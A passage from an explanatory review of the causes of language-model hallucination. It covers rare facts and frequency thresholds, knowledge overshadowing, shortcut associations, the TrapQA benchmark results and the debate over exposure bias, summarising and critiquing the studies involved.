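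When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the plateau was shorter, because the model could learn from the frequent people how to connect names with details. Afterwards, it learned about the rare people more slowly. With a short training run or a very large population, the model still ended up with more knowledge in total if the data was uneven. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked even better.

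They also tested the models on people who did not appear in training. At the plateau, the models' predictions for these people matched how common each answer was. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about the unseen people.

If there are 200 equally common birth cities, a model that gives each a probability of 1/200 has a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. If it instead puts 60% on one arbitrary city and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss for people absent from its training data rises to about 6.2. Zucchet and colleagues identified overconfidence by comparing the models with a baseline like the even 1/200 prediction, which is the best possible without any knowledge of individuals. The models were still less confident about people absent from the training data than about people in it.

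The statistical bound does not require this overconfidence, since a calibrated model can spread its probability evenly over the possible answers. But training did not penalize Zucchet and colleagues' models for overconfidence about people who never appear in the training text, because those people contribute nothing to the loss.

During the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the models lost much of their knowledge of the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the new data reduced how much the models had forgotten by the end of fine-tuning, but did not prevent the initial drop. The models were small and the text artificial, so the timing could differ in a large model trained on ordinary documents.

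### Few mentions or few wordings?

Rare facts also usually appear in fewer wordings. Thousands of documents describe Dante's birth in many different ways, while Lindqvist's may appear in a single sentence of a parish history. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents, which removed both mentions and wordings, so we can't determine from their experiment which matters more.

An earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) comes closer to separating them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, repeated word for word, accuracy was 9.7%. When each had five, with different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy was 96.6%. The model design and training settings were the same in both cases.

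The models trained on one biography per person had memorised the text and could continue it almost perfectly, but they could not answer questions about it. A larger model did no better, even after 1,350 passes through the text.

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the network's internal state at different points in the text. When the network had trained on one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was only about 2% accurate until just before the employer appeared. The network had apparently linked the employer to the birthday, city and university that always came before it. A question that contains only the person's name provides none of those cues. When the network had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six details almost perfectly before any of them appeared.

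Some errors on rare facts may therefore be recall failures caused by too little variety in how the training text states those facts. Research from 2026 suggests that large models often store rare facts but fail to recall them. Training data about well-documented people can also improve recall of facts about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li included varied biographies for only some people, accuracy also improved for people with a single biography.

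Wording cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gu and colleagues gave every person's biography the same variety by shuffling its sentences each time it appeared and choosing one of five templates for each detail. They also tested the models on sentence openings like those in training, not on unfamiliar questions. Their 70-million-parameter model still learned almost nothing.

It is less certain whether documents also state rare facts less clearly. In Kandpal and colleagues' study, people and models given the right Wikipedia passage did better on questions about rare facts than on those about common ones, which suggests the opposite. Articles on obscure subjects are often short, which may make the answer easier to find. Other web pages could state rare facts less clearly, but the check on 300 documents did not compare rare and common facts.

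### Too little data, false data and lopsided data

Surveys often list "biased training data" as a cause of hallucination, a phrase that can refer to several problems. One is that the corpus has too little text about Lindqvist for a model to learn where she was born. The experiments above mostly concern this problem, and the obvious remedy is more text about her, preferably in varied wordings.

The corpus may also contain false statements about her. Suppose that 30 pages place her birth in Uppsala and 10 in Falun, in otherwise identical sentences. Cross-entropy training then pushes the model toward a probability of 75% for Uppsala and 25% for Falun. The resulting errors come from fitting the text accurately, so more text with the same mixture of claims would not help. Alansari and Luqman list conflicting training data and confusion between similar entities as reasons why a model might name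 Dammam as the capital of Saudi Arabia.

Scattered errors may do less harm than repeated ones. For one dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write 40 versions of each biography. The model added irrelevant and sometimes invented details, which usually differed between versions. Models trained on this text stored only slightly fewer bits per parameter. But this experiment does not show what happens when many pages repeat the same falsehood, as with a popular myth.

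The corpus can also be misleading when every statement in it is true, as with the many Swedish composers from Stockholm. Deleting false pages or adding more true text in the same proportions would not stop a model from guessing Stockholm for Lindqvist.

Differences between languages and regions can involve any of these problems. Lamba and colleagues describe research in which models responded to Arabic prompts with ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne instead of culturally appropriate equivalents. These answers reflect unbalanced training data, but they are not false statements, so they do not show that the models hallucinate more in Arabic.

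The frequency threshold gives a reason to expect more factual errors in poorly documented languages and specialist fields. Even Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training text for OLMo 2, an open family of models, according to Gu and colleagues. They also found a threshold for a narrow mathematical skill, calculating the slope between two points, when they varied the share of training text that covered it. However, their biographies were in English, and Kandpal and colleagues scored only the English answers from BLOOM, a multilingual model, so neither study measured the gap between languages.

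Collecting another general web corpus may not fill these gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared the document counts for TriviaQA questions in five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that were rare in one corpus were usually rare in the others. Rewriting the text a developer already has may work better. Gu and colleagues added very short summaries giving people's names, birth dates and occupations to a collection of real Wikipedia biographies, without increasing the collection's share of the training text. This roughly tripled the frequency of each fact, and a model with 410 million parameters learned 20 times as many facts.

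## Why does a common association displace the correct answer?

Even when a model has learned a rare fact, it may give a more common answer instead. For example, a model that answers "Stockholm" for every Swedish composer will often be right, but it will be wrong about Ada Lindqvist.

A rule of this type is called a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Most of the paper's examples come from image recognition, but later researchers have used the idea to explain false statements by language models.

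### Rules that work until the data changes

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shape. Classifying them by the shape itself would also have fitted the training pictures, so the network could not have inferred which rule the researchers wanted.

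Ordinary tests do not expose a shortcut, because the test examples usually contain the same pattern as the training examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Similarly, the language model BERT could often pick the correct argument in one test just by checking for the word "not".

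More data rarely removes shortcuts, because a larger dataset usually contains the same patterns, such as cows standing on grass. Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works. Teacher forcing may also create shortcuts, and so may cues in tables and graphs in the prompt.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence of this effect in language models. In an inference task, the model reads a premise and decides whether a second statement follows from it. For example, the premise might be that Lindqvist gave a concert in Stockholm, and the second statement that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden. The second statement is true but does not follow from the premise. As summarized in *Understanding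 Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), models sometimes relied on whether the second statement appeared in their pretraining text rather than on the premise. McKenna and colleagues also found a bias related to relative frequency.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A fact can be much less common than another without being rare. If questions about the two have similar wording, a model can answer with the one mentioned a hundred thousand times in its training data when the correct one has a thousand mentions. For a fact with only ten mentions, there may be no more common fact that similar questions ask about.

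*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *knowledge overshadowing* for errors in which a model follows one condition in a question and neglects another. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may name Kim Jong Un, who fits the country but not the profession. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often such errors occur.

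They consider two groups of training statements that share some of their words but have different answers. If the common group has m statements and the rare group has n, the *relative popularity* is P = m/n. The *relative length* L compares the whole prompt with the part that distinguishes the rare question:

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the only distinguishing token is "singer" and the other six are shared, so L = 7.

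Zhang and colleagues measure overshadowing with the relative hallucination rate, R. Suppose a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common prompts, where it is correct, and to 45% of the rare prompts, where it is wrong. R is then 0.45/0.90, or 50%.

To control P and L exactly, the researchers trained models on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and the model size S from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one at a time. R rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

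R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

Here α, β and γ set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which the fitted rate is zero.

Suppose, using invented figures, that R is 20% when P is 5 and 50% when P is 50. Each tenfold increase in P then adds 30 percentage points, and P_c is about 1.08, so overshadowing would begin almost as soon as one answer became more common than the other. Each doubling of P adds about 9 points, so R would be 29% at P = 10 and 59% at P = 100. The relationship cannot hold once P passes about 2,300, because the formula would then give more than 100%.

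The design helps to separate relative frequency from rarity. In the sets that Zhang and colleagues describe, the rare group has one statement, and P rises because the common group grows. The rare statement therefore appears no less often in training as P increases. It may still make up a smaller share of the text, and that share also mattered in Gu and colleagues' experiments on frequency thresholds.

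Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on artificial facts written in ordinary language. In one set, the answer was "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. They predicted the error rates from the lines fitted to random tokens, and the predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which is like predicting 54% when the actual rate is 50%.

The finding that larger models overshadow more is less secure. The paper reports a training set of 19.6 million tokens in the text and 1.96 million in a table, and either is tiny for a model with billions of parameters. The largest models also came from different families. Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts. Both findings could hold, because a model could store more rare facts and still give the common answer more often when two prompts are similar. But results from training on random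 tokens are weak evidence that large assistants behave this way.

The evidence from ordinary text consists mainly of examples. When Zhang and colleagues asked the open model OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. GPT-4o correctly said that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had a 0% chance of being alive, but answered 50% when the researchers described the box at greater length. The longer description increased L without changing the word "dead".

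Zhang and colleagues also derived an upper bound on a model's prediction error for the common statements. This bound falls as m and L increase, which suggests why a model generalises the common pattern more readily, but it does not directly apply to the error on the rare statements.

Their method for reducing these errors gives some evidence that the correct answer is often available. They remove a word from the question, such as "African" from a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning. For each likely answer, they then subtract the model's log-probability without the word from its log-probability with the word.

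Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 0.30 when the request includes "African" and 0.40 when it doesn't, while a researcher who fits the request gets 0.10 and 0.01. The ratios are 0.75 and 10, so the method chooses the second person. On one of the overshadowing tests, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 41.4% to 65.0%, though more than a third of the answers were still wrong. The model had already given the recovered answers some probability, but had not ranked them first.

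### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues constructed their own statements, so they knew which words the statements shared. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, start from an error and search the prompt for the words that triggered it. They look for *subsequences*, which are tokens from the prompt in their original order but not necessarily adjacent.

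In one example, OLMo-7B had to complete a name beginning with "El" for a successful singer born in New York. Elvis Crespo fits, but the model could write Elton John, who was not born there. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John more likely. Elton John composed songs for the film, so its title is associated with him even in a sentence that gives no reason to choose him.

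Sun and colleagues measure the association between an output o and a subsequence s as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o appears, given that s is in the prompt) / P(o appears)]

If "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs but in 8% of outputs when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*, Ψ is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the subsequences had independent effects, the log-probability of an answer would be its baseline plus the sum of its associations. If two answers have the same baseline, and the associations add up to 4.0 for the wrong one and 2.5 for the right one, the wrong answer is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely. If the sums are nearly equal, the choice between the answers depends largely on random sampling.

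Words in real prompts do not have independent effects, and Sun and colleagues present this calculation as an intuition rather than a proof. They also analyse a simplified network, where the pressure to correct an association during training has an upper limit proportional to how often the subsequence appears, multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction and the training data. If a pattern appears in one of every 1,000 contexts and the gap is 10 percentage points, the product is 0.0001. If a pattern appears in one of every million contexts and the gap is 90 points, the product is 0.0000009, less than a hundredth as large. A large error on a rare pattern can therefore persist while training corrects small errors on common ones.

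Their tracing algorithm works as follows:

1. It creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with tokens that the model represents similarly, such as "weeks" for "years".
2. It runs the model on these variants and records which outputs contain the same false statement.
3. It scores each single token from the original prompt by how strongly its presence is associated with that statement, and keeps the best 20.
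4. It extends these by one token at a time, again keeping the best 20 at each length.

To check the result, the researchers placed the subsequence in new text that was either random or written by other language models. When the subsequences were half as long as the original prompts, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters repeated the same false statement in 46.5% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the best standard method of finding influential words. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its web address but described a famous 2014 paper on the Adam training method instead. Fragments of the address still led it to describe the Adam paper when the rest of the prompt was nonsense.

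The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because it searches for almost the same property the test measures. The score also does not subtract how often the false statement would appear without the subsequence. In one category of questions about numbers, all the standard methods scored above 50%, so some of those statements may be likely after almost any prompt. The difference is more informative for biographies, where the new algorithm scored 29% and the best standard method scored 4.9%.

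Sun and colleagues also checked whether the associations came from the training text. OLMo's corpus is public, so they could measure what share of the documents containing a trigger also contained the false output. The higher this share, the more often the trigger tended to reproduce the false statement (correlation 0.72). In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, they describe the associations that displace the correct answer as "more frequent but non-factual". The correlation supports this account, but they did not retrain OLMo without those documents to see whether the errors disappeared.

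### True training data and false answers

An association in the training text can mislead a model even if the text contains no false statements. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *KSHSeek* how commercial models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This is correct for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. The researchers suggest that the models had learned the comparison from version numbers and book indexes, but did not test this explanation on the commercial models.

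Their own experiments used models with 124 million to 1.1 billion parameters and questions whose answers appeared in an accompanying passage. They classified an error as a "knowledge-shortcut hallucination" if the answer contained words that were missing from the passage and question but present in closely related training examples. From three of the four training sets, they removed about 0.5% of the examples, choosing ones that were similar to examples in other sets. This reduced these errors by 6.5% when they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters.

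The classification is indirect, because a word can appear in similar training examples without those examples having caused the error. It also compares the answer with five new answers to the same prompt. The paper's text describes this check as a search for answers that vary, but the formula selects answers that stay the same. An answer based on a strong shortcut could be very consistent, so a search for varying answers could miss it.

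*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by varying the strength of an association. The researchers generated 20,000 people with six personal details each and linked surnames to some of the details, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The surname determined each linked detail with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers chose the detail at random. With 200 possible cities and a ρ of 0.9, the surname would indicate the right city for slightly more than 90% of people.

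As ρ increased, the models made more confident errors that matched the surname. The researchers tested several ways of detecting false answers, including measures of the model's uncertainty and a classifier trained on its internal state. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but all performed much worse as ρ approached 0.9. The same happened when the researchers added the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

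Calibration helps explain this. For a person missing from the training data, a calibrated model should be about 90% confident in the city that the surname suggests. It will be wrong for about one such person in ten, with the same confidence as when it is right, so a detector based on confidence cannot tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Wang and colleagues argue from a simplified mathematical model that any system that generalises well will learn such a correlation. If a system only memorised individuals, unfamiliar people would be easy to detect, but the system would hardly generalise.

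The researchers also fine-tuned models to answer "I don't know" about people absent from the training data. At higher values of ρ, the models refused fewer questions about such people and gave fewer correct answers about the people they had seen. The decline was similar for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, but this range is too narrow to show whether much larger models would have the same problem. The test also counts refusal as the right response even when a guess from the surname would usually be correct.

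Wang and colleagues tested larger models, giving GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two open models the factual questions in SimpleQA. They measured overlap by taking the Wikipedia articles that mentioned the names in either the question or the model's answer and calculating the share that mentioned both. If 200 articles mentioned at least one and 40 of those mentioned both, the overlap was 0.2. When overlap was higher, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their confidence in their answers higher and repeated the same answer more often. For the open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most hallucination detectors were barely better than chance when overlap was highest.

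This agrees with the experiment on surnames, but overlap does not measure only misleading associations, because a correct answer also tends to appear in the same articles as the subject of the question. The result shows that false answers are harder to detect when question and answer are closely associated, but it does not prove that the association caused the errors.

### Einstein, Fermi and the wrong choice

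The models in the surname experiment guessed about unfamiliar people without the facts they needed. Hu and colleagues tested whether a common association could also cause errors when a model had the relevant facts. They built TrapQA, a set of two-option questions, and proposed a mathematical model of the errors.

In this *latent key-task model*, a *key* is a cue in the prompt and a *task* is what the model does in response to it, such as recalling a particular relationship. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is a weighted sum over all pairs of keys and tasks:

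P(y | z) = ∑ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

For example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The words "50 metres" suggest walking, because people usually walk such distances, but the user has to drive to get the car to the car wash. Hu and colleagues call it *key-selection bias* when the more common but less relevant cue, here the distance, determines the answer.

A question with two options, Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, illustrates *task-retrieval bias*. The question describes a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate special relativity, so the answer must be Fermi. But the training text links special relativity to Einstein so often that a model may ignore the word "not" and answer "Einstein".

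Let the subscript s mark the shortcut and an asterisk the correct answer, and let π(k, t) be the frequency of a key and task together in the pretraining text. The main theorem is

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] · [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

The sign ≳ means "at least approximately". Suppose the pair that leads to Einstein is 20 times as common as the pair that leads to Fermi, and each pair gives its own answer with the same probability. Einstein is then 20 times as likely as Fermi, or about 95% to 5% if these are the only two answers.

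The theorem depends heavily on Assumption 3.1, which states that the prompt does not change the balance between the two candidates. By Bayes' rule, the balance should be

P(k_s | z) / P(k* | z) = [P(z | k_s) / P(z | k*)] · [π(k_s) / π(k*)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the prompt fits each candidate. The assumption sets it to one, so only frequency in the training text remains. A second assumption does the same for tasks. Hu and colleagues also define the shortcut as the more frequent pair and assume that it leads to its answer at least as confidently as the correct pair does. Together, these premises come close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

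The result can reverse if the model takes the prompt into account. Suppose the statement about special relativity fits Fermi 50 times better than Einstein. The initial ratio of 20 to 1 in Einstein's favour becomes 20 to 50, and the probability of Fermi rises to about 71%. Whether a model makes the error therefore depends on how much weight it gives the decisive statement, and the theorem does not determine that weight.

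Hu and colleagues say they chose these assumptions to simplify the analysis. In an appendix, they allow the prompt to raise or lower the weight of each pair by up to a factor B. The shortcut still displaces the correct answer if its total frequency is more than B² times that of the correct pairs and it leads to its answer with high enough probability. With B = 5, the ratio would have to exceed 25. This version is more realistic, but nobody has measured B or the frequencies for the models in the study. A second theorem shows that a model that prefers the wrong answer must differ from an ideal predictor by a certain amount, but it does not explain why the model prefers that answer.

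### Testing whether the model had the facts

The experiments provide better evidence than the theorem. For the Scientist QA part, Hu and colleagues collected Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists and found pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. Removing faulty items left 2,925 questions.

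In one question, most of the description fits both Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, but the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked whether each man had received the prize. If a model answers both of these *probes* correctly but still chooses Einstein, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the error.

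They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with low and high levels of reasoning, and the chat and reasoning versions of DeepSeek V3.2. None could search the web. The first column of results covers all questions, with only the two names given as options:

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Wrong when both probes were right | Share of errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|
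| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

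In six of the eight configurations, more than half of the errors occurred on questions for which the model had answered both probes correctly. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with the others because Gemini also wrote the questions.

A model can answer a probe correctly without having the fact, because each probe is a yes-or-no question and a guess is right half the time. If a model has one fact and guesses the other, it should get both probes right about as often as it gets only one right. Lucky guesses could therefore account for about as many errors with two correct probes as there are errors with only one.

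Claude at the low setting made 424 errors with both probes right and 266 with one right, so guessing would leave about 158 of the 424 unexplained. The corresponding counts were 66 and 107 for Claude at the high setting, and 140 and 152 for DeepSeek's reasoning version. Guessing could explain all the errors with both probes right in those last two configurations, but not in the other six. This rough calculation probably overstates the effect of luck, because it assumes every wrong probe was a random guess.

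When the prompt contained full profiles of both scientists, six configurations made no errors. Claude at the low setting was wrong on 0.17% of questions, and DeepSeek's chat version on 3.38%. The models could therefore usually apply the decisive fact when the prompt supplied it, but had difficulty recalling it from their weights while comparing two similar people. This result also counts against Assumption 3.1, because the prompt clearly shifted the balance between the candidates.

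### Is the more famous scientist the shortcut?

Every configuration Hu and colleagues tested made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous than the correct one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply favoured famous names. They measured fame by the length of a person's Wikipedia page, its number of views and its external links. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions. For GPT-5.2 at the high setting, the error rate was 8.20% on these questions and 13.52% on the rest.

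A likely reason is that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. The probes support this. In all eight configurations, when a model answered only one probe correctly, it made more errors if it had missed the fact that excluded the wrong scientist than if it had missed the fact about the right one. For GPT-5.2 at the high setting, the error rates were 46% and 32%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is an association between a person and a particular award, institution or role, not fame in general. All eight configurations missed the same ten questions, most of them about education or awards. Shared associations could explain this, but so could unusually hard questions or errors in the answer key.

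DeepSeek's chat version was almost as confident in its wrong answers, at an average of 84.9 out of 100, as in its correct ones. Other models were less confident when wrong. Gemini at the low setting averaged 76 for wrong answers and 97 for correct ones. When Hu and colleagues ran Scientist QA on a small Llama model, detectors that used only the model's internal state or its uncertainty did slightly better than chance. A detector that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles separated right and wrong answers almost perfectly.

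### Everyday questions with a tempting answer

The second part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday choices in which a common association suggests the wrong action. In one, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. The inspector needs the trailer there to test its brakes, but one of the models chose walking.

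Hu and colleagues started from a database of words that people associate with each other. GPT turned some of these associations into questions, Claude checked the questions, and the researchers removed weak ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was wrong on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat on 36.4%. At least one of the four models was wrong on 211 of the 500 questions.

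A failure to recall obscure facts cannot explain most of these errors, because the questions state or clearly imply what the user needs to do. But the error rates alone do not show that a tempting association was responsible. To show that, researchers would need to compare them with the error rates on matching questions that have the same practical requirement but no tempting association. Choosing an unsuitable action is also not quite the same as stating a falsehood.

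Neither part of TrapQA tests whether the wrong associations were more frequent in the training text, because the researchers had no access to the models' corpora. They acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and does not show that frequency caused each error. Researchers could test this directly by repeating Scientist QA on OLMo, counting how often each scientist appears with the award or institution in question in its training text, and checking whether the errors follow those counts.

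## Does teacher forcing cause hallucination?

Some researchers blame hallucination on teacher forcing, the training procedure that bases every prediction on real text, rather than on common associations in the training text. One argument is that the model handles its own mistakes badly because it never had to continue from them during training. Another is that the real text can reveal so much of an answer that the model never learns to produce the hard part.

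### Real text in training, the model's own text in use

As before, the training loss for a text of T tokens is

L = −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

In use, the model draws each new token x̂ₜ from

p(x̂ₜ | x̂₁, …, x̂ₜ₋₁)

The hats mark tokens that the model generated. Suppose the training text contains "Ada Lindqvist was born in Falun and grew up near its copper mine". During training, the model makes its next prediction from "born in Falun", even if it gave "Stockholm" a probability of 60%. When generating text, if it writes "Stockholm", it must continue from "born in Stockholm". Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*.

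Exposure bias is a poor explanation for the first mistake in an answer, because until then the context contains only the user's question and whatever correct text the model has already produced. It matters mainly for what the model writes after that mistake.

### How fast could errors build up?

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) use a result from imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, to analyse the problem. A driving program trained only on recordings of a good driver, for example, may never see how to get back onto the road. Similarly, a model trained with teacher forcing copies human writers and sees only the contexts they produced.

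Let ε be the model's average error per token on real text, and R its total expected error when it continues from its own text. The result, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010, is

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

The lower figure applies if errors do not build up. The upper figure applies in the worst case, where one error spoils every token after it. An error can occur at each of T positions with probability ε, and each error can spoil up to T tokens.

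For a 500-token answer with an error rate of 0.001 per token, the lower figure is 0.5 expected errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The upper figure is 250 errors, half of all the tokens, which is too loose to be of much use for a real answer. For answers longer than 1,000 tokens, the upper figure exceeds the number of tokens.

A related argument appears in several places, including a talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token is wrong with probability ε, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.001, that probability is 61% for 500 tokens but only 0.7% for 5,000, which means long answers would almost always contain an error.

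The calculation treats every token as an independent draw with the same risk. In practice, the end of a familiar name is far easier to predict than an obscure birthplace, and some questions are much harder than others. If 99 answers in 100 contain no slips and the other contains 50, the average is still 0.5 per answer, but only 1% of answers contain a slip, not 39%. The formula also assumes that there is only one correct answer and that the model cannot correct itself. Errors can also compound, if one false statement makes the next more likely.

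### Measuring the damage

From 2015, researchers proposed many ways to reduce exposure bias, such as replacing some of the real tokens in training with the model's own predictions. By 2019, others were asking whether the problem was serious.

Schmidt (2019) argued in *Generalization in Generation* that training on real text follows directly from the chain rule and the goal of making the training text as probable as possible. A large enough network could in principle match its training text this way, so Schmidt describes exposure bias as a failure to generalise to unfamiliar contexts. On this view, many proposed remedies work by stopping the model from fitting the training text too closely.

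He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured the effect of exposure bias directly. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue openings taken either from real articles or from its own output. If exposure bias were serious, the model should do much better after real openings, and the difference should grow as the openings get longer. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the difference was about 1% or less and did not grow as the openings lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters gave the text an average quality of 3.61 out of 5 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 tokens from the model. The difference in how well the text fitted its context was about 3%.

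The researchers then damaged the openings on purpose. When they shuffled all the words, the model's continuations were clearly worse, but they improved as the model wrote more. He et al. call this "self-recovery", and it is evidence against the worst case in the bound, where the model never recovers.

They also tested ScratchGAN, a model trained without teacher forcing. It usually predicted the next word slightly better after its own text than after real text, the reverse of exposure bias. But its developers acknowledged that it wrote worse text than models trained in the ordinary way.

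None of these measures covers factual accuracy. In one sample, the Wikipedia model wrote that the air force officer Frank Headlam had been "chief flying instructor at Moth City". The raters judged how grammatical, informative and logical each text was, so they could have given the sample a high score whether or not this claim was true.

### Hallucinated translations

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, counted hallucinations in a system trained to translate German medical text into English. They tested it on medical text and on four unfamiliar types of text: computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

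Hallucinations made up 1 to 2% of the medical translations, compared with 33 to 35% of the others. The system wrote "Do not drive or use machines" when translating a command from the Koran not to listen to those who deny the truth.

The researchers then trained the system further with a method called *minimum risk training*, in which it learns from its own output. The system writes four translations of each sentence, a program scores them against a human translation, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. On unfamiliar text, hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another. Translation quality on medical text barely changed.

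To see how a hallucination could continue once it had started, they compared the probabilities the system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, it gave the correct translation a higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave both about the same probability, so it was unlikely to penalise an early error much in later tokens. Minimum risk training widened the gap in favour of the correct translation.

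This is good evidence that exposure bias contributes to hallucination, but how much is uncertain. Minimum risk training also changes the goal from predicting the next token to producing a good whole sentence, which could reduce hallucinations by itself. Even if the entire reduction came from addressing exposure bias, it was only about a fifth of the hallucinations. The change of subject matter had a much larger effect.

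### Errors that the usual test misses

Arora and colleagues measured how errors build up in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it extend each to at most 512 tokens in total. The true next-word probabilities are unknown, so they approximated them with a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They compared the two models' predictions on real text and on text that GPT-2 had written.

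They define excess error as

(R − Tε) / Tε

If GPT-2 had a total error of 10 on real text and 14 on its own text, the excess would be 40%. The measured excess depended heavily on how the system chose each token. It was 61% for greedy decoding, 39% for plain random sampling and 25% for sampling with extra randomness. It was highest, at 70%, for beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. The excess grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

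*Perplexity*, a standard test score based on a model's average loss, doesn't capture this effect because it is calculated only on real text. For GPT-2, perplexity correlated almost perfectly with error on real text (0.9997) but much less with error on generated text (0.40).

An excess of 70% is far from the worst case. The upper bound allows a total error of about 500 times Tε, whereas Arora and colleagues found at most 1.7 times. The errors they measured also differ from false statements. Greedy decoding kept repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. The setting with the least excess error produced more coherent text, but that text included a reference to "General Grant's arrest at the Battle of Camp Amish", which never happened.

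### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Length may explain part of the disagreement. If excess error grows in proportion to length, an excess of 39% at 500 tokens corresponds to about 5% at 60 tokens. He et al. used plain random sampling and mostly tested openings of up to 60 tokens, so they could have missed such slow growth. They also used different measures, so the results can't be compared exactly.

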